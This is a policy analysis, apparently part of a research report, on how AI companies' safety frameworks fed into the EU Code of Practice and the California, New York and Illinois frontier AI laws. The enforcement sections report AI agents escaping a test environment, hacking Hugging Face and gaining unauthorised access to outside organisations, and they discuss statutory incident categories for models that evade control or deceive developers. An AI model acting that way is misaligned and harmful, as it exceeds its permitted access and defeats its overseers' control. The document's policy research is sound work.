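The strictest duties for general-purpose AI in the 2024 AI Act concern models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Act's definition. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' wide reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

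Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. It does not mention capability thresholds or a document like the RSP. The Code adds detail, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls operational guidance.

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. But according to the Code's objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that does so could still be in breach.

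According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce the duties until August 2026. They are now fully in force, unlike the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

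Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. The maximum fine is €15 million even for a company with a small turnover. Cornelißen adds that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with a company before ordering it to act. The company can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding. A company's promise could therefore become an enforceable duty without any legislator copying it into law.

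### Who drafted the safety chapter

Nine of the thirteen independent experts who led the drafting wrote the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Each chair had two vice-chairs. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the nine describe themselves as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, appointed by the Commission nine months earlier.

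The Code's drafters had ties to the network that produced the first templates. Markus Anderljung, one of Schaake's vice-chairs, worked at GovAI, which had advised British and EU officials on safety practices in 2023. Ideas about responsible scaling could have reached the Code through people like him, even if no one consulted a company's policy.

The text went through three drafts before the final version. The experts took comments on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 15 January 2025, and warned that provisions kept so far might still change, because they might not have reached them yet. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said the last round would draw on a survey, the working groups and workshops with model providers. The providers therefore had meetings with the drafters about their own concerns, in addition to the consultation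 open to other participants.

Some members of the European Parliament thought this access went too far. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they complained that most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but still called the Code too prescriptive and broader than the Act. The companies evidently influenced the text without getting everything they wanted.

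The drafters say little in the final chapter about where their ideas came from. Under each of the ten commitments they cite articles and recitals of the AI Act, and they name no company's policy. They base their list of the main systemic risks on the Act and on "international approaches". The only technical report they name as guidance is RAND's study of how to protect model weights. Any case for or against company influence therefore has to rest mostly on comparing the chapter with the companies' policies.

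### The commitments compared with company practice

The table compares each commitment with the twelve company frameworks that existed by late 2025. The counts come from METR's comparison of those frameworks and from SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Both describe the frameworks several months after the Code appeared. Some companies may have revised theirs to fit the Code by then, so the counts probably overstate how much the drafters could have copied. In the last column, "publish" includes documents that go only to the AI Office.

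| Commitment in the Code | What signatories do | Company practice | Strength of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Keep a state-of-the-art framework, assess it at least yearly and send it to the AI Office | Common: twelve companies had a framework | Publish and content |
| 2. Identifying risks | Cover four named risks and search for others | Common for weapons and cyberattacks; very few searched for unknown risks | Content |
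| 3. Analysing risks | Test models, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor models after release | Testing was common; the earliest frameworks had no numerical estimates of risk | Content |
| 4. Deciding whether to proceed | Set measurable risk tiers and proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Some: nine had capability thresholds, and six had conditions for halting both development and deployment | Safeguard |
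| 5. Safety measures | Use safeguards that withstand deliberate attack | Common: all twelve described safeguards | Safeguard |
| 6. Security measures | Protect models against specified kinds of attacker | Common: eleven covered the security of weights | Safeguard |
| 7. Model reports | Justify each release to the AI Office and attach outside evaluators' reports | Some: Anthropic promised results to its board, and to the public where possible | Publish and content |
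| 8. Responsibilities | Separate the people who manage a risk from those who monitor and audit | Almost none: only Anthropic described a risk executive in detail | Content |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Act already required such reports; the Code added the deadlines | Publish |
| 10. Records and transparency | Keep records for ten years and publish summaries where necessary | Common: all twelve had published their frameworks | Publish |

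The entries marked "content" are stronger than the label suggests. For example, a signatory must describe how it tests its models and then carry out the tests. But these entries do not require a company to meet a safeguard, because it can run a test and report the result without reaching any particular level of protection.

**Thresholds and the decision to proceed.** The fourth commitment is the most like a company framework. For each of the main risks, a signatory defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require, which amounts to an if-then commitment. In METR's bioweapons example, a company would define a tier for models that can guide a novice through the laboratory work and say in advance what protections such a model needs.

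The drafters also seem to have inherited the main weakness of the company frameworks, the lack of a definite risk tolerance. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored below 25% on defining one. Under the Code, a signatory must estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, but may use words like "moderate" or "critical". If the drafters had started from the standards used in aviation or nuclear power, they would probably have asked for a figure, or at least explained why nobody could supply one.

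The Code is stricter than the companies' frameworks in some respects. A signatory must leave a safety margin in case tests miss some of a model's abilities or people get around its safeguards. It must justify accepting the overall risk as well as each separate risk. It must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

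**Security.** Nearly all the company frameworks covered the theft of model weights, but the Code is unusually specific about the attackers to guard against. Signatories must at least protect against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. That description closely resembles one of the attacker categories in RAND's report, so the standard seems to have come from RAND rather than from a developer. An appendix to the Code lists protections, including encryption, a register of every copy of the weights, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

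**Governance.** The drafters had very little company practice to copy on governance. One accepted way to meet the eighth commitment is to make the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks from them. A different executive, with no responsibility for those businesses, then monitors the work, and an internal audit function checks whether the system is adequate. SaferAI's researchers had proposed almost the same division in February 2025, and both texts resemble long-standing practice in finance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide to interpreting this commitment, also relates it to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

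The Code's requirements for outside evaluators go well beyond the Seoul clause on outsiders. Signatories must have a model independently evaluated before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Few companies would have offered evaluators all of these terms unprompted.

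Publication is the one area where the Code asks for less than the companies already did. Signatories must give the AI Office the full framework, but they need to publish only a summary, with commercially sensitive material removed, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A signatory could therefore comply with the Code and still publish less than Anthropic did in 2023.

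### Whether the Code builds on Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it wrote that the Code would set a baseline through mandatory frameworks that "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". "Mandatory" is too strong, since signing is voluntary, but the claim that the frameworks build on Anthropic's policy is partly right.

The influence of company frameworks on the Code is strongest where the Act gives no detail. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks, but a legislator could have met that aim with a licence, a fixed list of tests or a technical standard. The Code instead requires each company to write its own framework, with capability thresholds and safeguards for each threshold. That form came from the policies that Anthropic and others had adopted since 2023. The rule that a company must always have a tier its model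 has not reached also looks like Anthropic's in particular. In its first RSP, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

Other parts of the Code draw more on the Act, and the commitments on cybersecurity and serious incidents closely follow the wording of its duties. The drafters traced their list of risks to a recital of the Act. Anthropic's announcement mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks the Code covers. The list also includes harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which was not among the dangers the first RSP focused on.

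Even where the content came from outside the Act, Anthropic was only one possible source. METR's page, the British list and the Seoul commitments contained much of the same material, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks by the time the experts began drafting. The experts could have written the fourth commitment from any of these documents, and nothing in the chapter shows which they used.

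Under its first RSP, Anthropic deliberately ignored rivals' models when judging danger. The Code departs from this by exempting a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little from stealing the weaker model. But it also means that the least cautious developer can lower the security required of developers with less capable models by making its own model available to download.

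I think there is good evidence for a fairer version of Anthropic's claim, which is that the Code builds on a kind of document Anthropic was the first company to adopt. That evidence supports the third link on the framework, the thresholds and the promise not to proceed, but gives it little support on governance, incidents and outside evaluation.

The Code may also let companies influence the rules after drafting ends. Its glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and signatories will often have to meet at least that standard. If one company develops a better safeguard, the AI Office could reasonably ask why its rivals have not adopted something similar. Of all these rules, this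 comes closest to a legal race to the top. But best practice would fall if the leading providers agreed to expect less of themselves.

Companies have also begun to take content for their frameworks from the Code. METR's (2025) outline for a company safety framework marks which sections derive from the Code or the Act. A framework written from that outline would resemble the Code because its writers had copied the Code, so similarities between the Code and later company documents cannot show that the Code borrowed from companies.

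### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere. Many of the others are small European firms whose models are probably not powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks, seven have signed the Code's safety chapter. The other five are Meta, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either.

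Mistral signed the Code even though it had not kept its Seoul promise, which demanded much less. Mistral is French and sells its models in the EU, where the Act applies to it whether or not it signs, so signing probably looked like the easier way to comply. This suggests that law can influence a company that Anthropic's example and a pledge to governments had not.

Signatories also have a say in how the Code works through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that helps apply it consistently. The taskforce should make the rules easier to follow, but companies could also use it to argue for lenient readings of words like "appropriate", which occurs throughout the text.

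### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its public release. On most of these subjects, the Code goes well beyond what companies had promised. The Commission did not write to every provider, because it was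 already in close contact with some of them.

By then several companies had lost control of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was already running its own tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

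In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's duty to report, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Code is broader. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within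 five days of learning that their model was involved. But breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, so if Küsters is right, the Commission may be unable to penalise a company for breaking its commitments on models still in testing.

The Commission asked both companies new questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

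In an open letter that Uuk describes in the same issue, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. The EU already has some independent expertise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the Act's scientific panel, led the scoring of company policies against the British list in 2023.

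Enforcement reported up to late November consisted of requests for information, with no fines or orders to withdraw a model. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation, monitoring and incidents. They did not directly test Measure 4.2, which requires a company to hold back a model if it cannot show that the model's risks are acceptable.

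## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills written by Senator Wiener, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter of the two. Wiener had proposed a form of responsible scaling in SB 294 before any company published a policy, yet he defended both later bills by arguing that they codified what companies had already promised. If he was right, the third link in the developers' case, that public rules took their content from the companies, holds in the United States. The wording of SB 53 supports his argument much better than the wording of SB 1047 does.

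### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required the protocol to describe the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down. The protocol also had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it.

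Beyond paperwork, the bill would have required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model, or put it to practical use, if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. From 2026 it would have needed an independent audit every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. In METR's bioweapons example, the developer decides whether its protections are good enough, but SB 1047 would have made that a legal question.

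In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from his office, Wiener called the bill a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". This was true of the protocol, since the Seoul signatories had promised a few months earlier to publish frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. But they had not promised annual audits, a shutdown capability or signed statements of compliance, and each company could decide for itself how much risk was too much. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice, none of which develops frontier models. Wiener also had a political reason to present the bill as modest, so his description is weak evidence of where its content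 came from.

An earlier version would have tied the law more closely to the best company practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 text, lists the guidance that developers would have had to follow, including safety practices used by developers of comparable models, standards that academic or non-profit experts commonly recognised, and guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. If one company introduced a better test, the law might have obliged its rivals to use it too, which would have given the race to the top legal force. Academic and non-profit experts and NIST could also have raised the standard.

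Later texts weakened this duty. The final SB 1047 required developers to take account of industry best practices when reviewing their protocols each year. SB 53 requires them only to describe their approach to incorporating such practices. The March version of SB 1047 also barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. This was the clearest duty to pause development, but it was removed before the bill reached the governor, and the final version restricted only a model's use and release.

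In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also disliked applying strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a coalition of industry associations had made a similar complaint about model size in spring 2024.

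Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The duties had changed much more than the range of models covered, so the duties were probably the larger obstacle, despite the emphasis of the veto message. The expert advice he received in between may also have persuaded him to accept a threshold based on computing power.

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that nobody can enforce the industry's voluntary promises and that they "rarely work out well for the public". He added that the debate over SB 1047 had forced major AI labs to be specific about the protections they could offer through policy and oversight. By his account, the bill influenced the companies even though it failed, which is the reverse of the developers' case that their policies shape the law.

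### The California Report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, for advice on what to do instead. Their working group published its final advice on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

The writers all listed a university or the Carnegie Endowment as their affiliation. The draft's reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who were then also helping to write the EU Code. California and the EU therefore received advice from some of the same people. Britain had similarly received advice from the network around ARC in 2023.

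The working group's principle was "trust but verify". The group thought governments should use the companies' expertise, since the companies know most about their own models, but that independent people should be able to check the companies' claims. It recommended more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It did not argue for or against any particular bill.

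Bommasani and colleagues relied partly on historical evidence. Besides the tobacco industry, they discussed energy companies, which had recorded the risks of climate change in internal documents, and the early internet, where initial design decisions lasted even as new dangers appeared. They stressed that AI companies need not have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. They also gave examples of rules that had supported both innovation and public trust, such as seat belt laws, building codes and pesticide regulations.

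The group relied heavily on the *International AI Safety Report* for the science and used the companies' own publications for recent changes in risk. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had warned in February that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, and by May it had applied them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

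Each of these warnings referred to a threshold in the company's own safety framework. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, and these thresholds did give official advisers some of their evidence that the danger had grown since the veto. The effect was limited, because the advisers responded with principles about transparency and verification and did not call for limits on such models. They noted that many companies had published frameworks, but thought it was too early to tell whether real accountability would follow.

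### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later modifications. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework.

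The framework must address catastrophic risks. In the text from AGORA, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
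- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Several of the ten compulsory topics go beyond thresholds, safeguards and security. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, responds to incidents, and ensures that its staff carry out the framework. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Internal use matters because a developer may use its best model for months before selling it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks, normally every three months.

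A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Most of the required contents are simple, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute lets companies put all this in a system card, which many of them already publish with a new model, so this part of the law fits existing practice closely.

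Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes injury or death. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the rule on deception a world first.

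SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices the same danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

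Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million depending on how serious the violation was. That maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue, although a lawsuit by the state could embarrass it.

### The finding about industry best practice

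SB 53's opening findings are the most direct written evidence that the law codified developers' existing practice. The legislature declared that the major developers had made it "an industry best practice" to create, use and publish safety frameworks before any law required it. Because some companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, the legislature concluded that reporting should become mandatory and standardised.

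Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate, agreed with the legislature that company practice came first, and endorsed the bill for formalising that practice. In the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Jessica Newman, a Berkeley researcher who had reviewed the draft of the California Report, also described the bill as building on the companies' voluntary commitments.

The finding credits "the major artificial intelligence developers" together, with no statement that Anthropic's practice came first or that officials had copied a company's document. It appears beside two findings that credit the California Report, and the statute's wording borrows more from non-developers than from companies.

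One finding in SB 53 repeats word for word the report's sentence about protecting consumers while using industry expertise and recognising leading safety practices. The bill's definition of a framework begins with "documented technical and organizational protocols", as did SB 1047's definition of a safety protocol. Both bills also included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. SB 53's sponsors, like SB 1047's, were not developers, and the Secure AI Project joined two of the groups behind the earlier bill.

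Anthropic's first RSP may also have influenced one rule in SB 53, but the evidence shows at most that the two agree. SB 53 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse its model by saying that a rival's chatbot would give the same dangerous answer. Anthropic's first RSP left other companies' models out of its baseline for the same reason. However, SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, and anyone drafting such a law might notice the loophole.

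SB 53 most likely drew on several sources. The companies provided a working precedent, and a legal duty was easier to defend because many of them had already accepted it. Much of the legal language came from Wiener's earlier bill, and experts made the case for disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The third link in the developers' case is therefore sound for the basic duty to have and publish a framework, but weaker for the rest of the law.

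### What fell out on the way

California State Assembly staff analysed an earlier draft of SB 53. They called it narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047, and noted that it did not prescribe particular standards for companies' plans. The enacted text does not prescribe them either. The table compares the enacted text with METR's 2023 description and the final version of SB 1047.

| Element | METR, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53, 2025 |
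|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | The developer states which findings would make further scaling unsafe | No release or practical use at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer describes how it defines and assesses its own thresholds |
| Safeguards | Enough to contain the risk | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer describes how it applies safeguards |
| Pause | Be ready to pause if safeguards fall behind | A ban on release or use at unreasonable risk, and the ability to shut a model down | No duty to pause; the developer describes how it reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
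| Outside checks | Ways for outsiders to verify and criticise | An independent audit every year | No audit; the developer describes how it uses third parties and how far they were involved |

In every row of the table, a duty for the developer to act a certain way became a duty to describe how it acts. In METR's bioweapons example, SB 53 would let the developer decide both where the threshold lies and whether to stop when it cannot protect the weights.

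The legislature seems to have understood this. In its findings, it said it aimed to increase transparency, and added that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. SB 1047 would have legally required similar care.

Because a large developer must comply with its own framework, a promise to pause can still have legal force. The Attorney General could seek a penalty from a company that broke such a promise, but a company that never made one faces no such penalty. This part of the law therefore constrains the most cautious companies more than others, at least until those companies rewrite their frameworks.

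SB 53 added some protections that a company could not easily provide by itself. A developer can promise not to retaliate against staff, but it cannot give them a statutory right to sue or make its own misleading statements illegal. These rules make companies' disclosures somewhat more trustworthy, even though the law does not require anyone independent to check them.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two large states adopted versions of it within a year.

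New York's legislature passed its own, stricter RAISE Act in 2025. When Governor Hochul signed it that December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she had negotiated replaced the bill's main article. The new article, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law, and the same ten topics for a framework.

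New York's version also repeats California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word, so it is poor evidence that a second legislature studied the companies' frameworks and reached the same conclusion. It mainly shows that California's text had become the standard.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final law drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, and its fines are lower than originally proposed. But it is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, they must also file a statement identifying their owners and a contact person. The companies pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that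 runs the system, and the department can issue further rules.

That last power could matter most, because it lets New York's regulator tighten the requirements without a new statute, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. How far the regulator can go is uncertain, because the law lists disclosures it can build on but sets no safeguards that companies must meet.

Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois law, SB 315, uses the "same core regulatory template" as the other two. It also has the same ten framework topics as California's law. The table shows where the three statutes differ. The statutory text comes from AGORA for California, the New York State Senate for New York, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois.

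| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

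The main addition in Illinois is the audit. A large developer must hire a qualified third party with which it has no financial ties, and may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

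This is the "verify" half of the California experts' principle, and it answers one of the main complaints about SB 53. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute, including the duty to follow the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. In the bioweapons example, an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests it had promised without deciding whether those tests were good enough.

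The audit section of the Illinois law also suggests that content from SB 1047 survived the veto. Both texts call for the auditor to examine internal controls closely, and both mention the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The phrase is too specific to be a coincidence, although it may have reached Illinois through another bill. If the section does come from SB 1047, even indirectly, the most demanding part of the Illinois law originated in a bill sponsored by non-developers rather than in a company's policy.

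Anthropic influenced the details of Illinois's AI accountability bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The article doesn't separate Anthropic's requests from the others', so we cannot tell whether the company asked for the delay. The amendments may have made the audits more workable, more lenient or both.

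### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it makes much of the evidence about compliance confidential. The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain companies' incident reports or their assessments of internal use. The state's first report on incidents is not due until January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, combined information.

The visible effect is mostly on documents. The Future of Life Institute noticed fuller frameworks as compliance dates approached, which suggests that the largest developers took the duty to publish seriously, but the frameworks do not show that the companies followed them. An outsider who suspects a breach can do little more than compare a company's framework with its transparency reports and ask the Attorney General to investigate.

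The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to implement the law, on 10 November 2026 (Ziosi, 2026). Scott Singer, who had also been a lead writer of the California Report, led the team of thirteen writers. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which acting too early may fix bad policies in place and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The law is supposed to resolve this by producing the evidence that later rules will need.

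Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has basic choices to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say more should follow.

One of their recommendations is to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they point to models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases in 2026. Under SB 53, however, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone would probably count only if it had also deceived its own developer in a way that materially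 increased catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU Code, by contrast, have agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. New York and Illinois shortened California's reporting deadline but kept its definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws may miss the same cases.

The Carnegie study also discloses where its contributors went next. Cuéllar, who helped lead the California Report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. Two others moved to Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to the disclosure, all five finished their work on the study before moving, and nothing in it suggests that a company influenced the advice California received in 2025.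 But the people who advise on these laws, administer them and work for the companies they regulate come from a fairly small group, much as they did in 2023.

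## Whether non-developers could have supplied the same templates

Before Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023, a federal agency, a group at Berkeley and two mixed teams of academics and company staff had described most of what such a policy contains. This counts against the fourth link in the developers' case, that non-developers would not have supplied the content as well or as soon. But someone also has to persuade a government that companies can follow the rules and stay in business, and an outsider who writes excellent rules may have no way to show what they would cost.

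### What existed before the first RSP

Some of the ideas came from older industries, though someone had to adapt them to AI. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and engineers were writing safety cases for hazardous systems long before anyone proposed one for a language model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a methods paper on safety cases from the journal *Safety and Reliability*, and a 2012 article by Abrahamsen and Aven on why the authorities, and not the industry, need to define acceptable risk. ISO 31000, an international standard, covers risk management in general.

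Congress gave part of that job to NIST, the federal standards agency, in 2020. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023, eight months before the RSP. Following ISO 31000 and other standards, NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. It asks organisations to assign clear responsibilities, identify the risks of an AI system, measure them and then deal with the most serious. NIST also wrote that, where catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage them well enough, which is close to the pause in METR's example.

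NIST did not say how much risk is too much. It left each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance where no established guideline exists, so its guidance had the same gap that Campos and colleagues later found in company frameworks. The guidance is also voluntary, covers AI of every kind, and does not specify which tests would show that a model can help with a bioweapon. Private businesses were among the more than 240 organisations that contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

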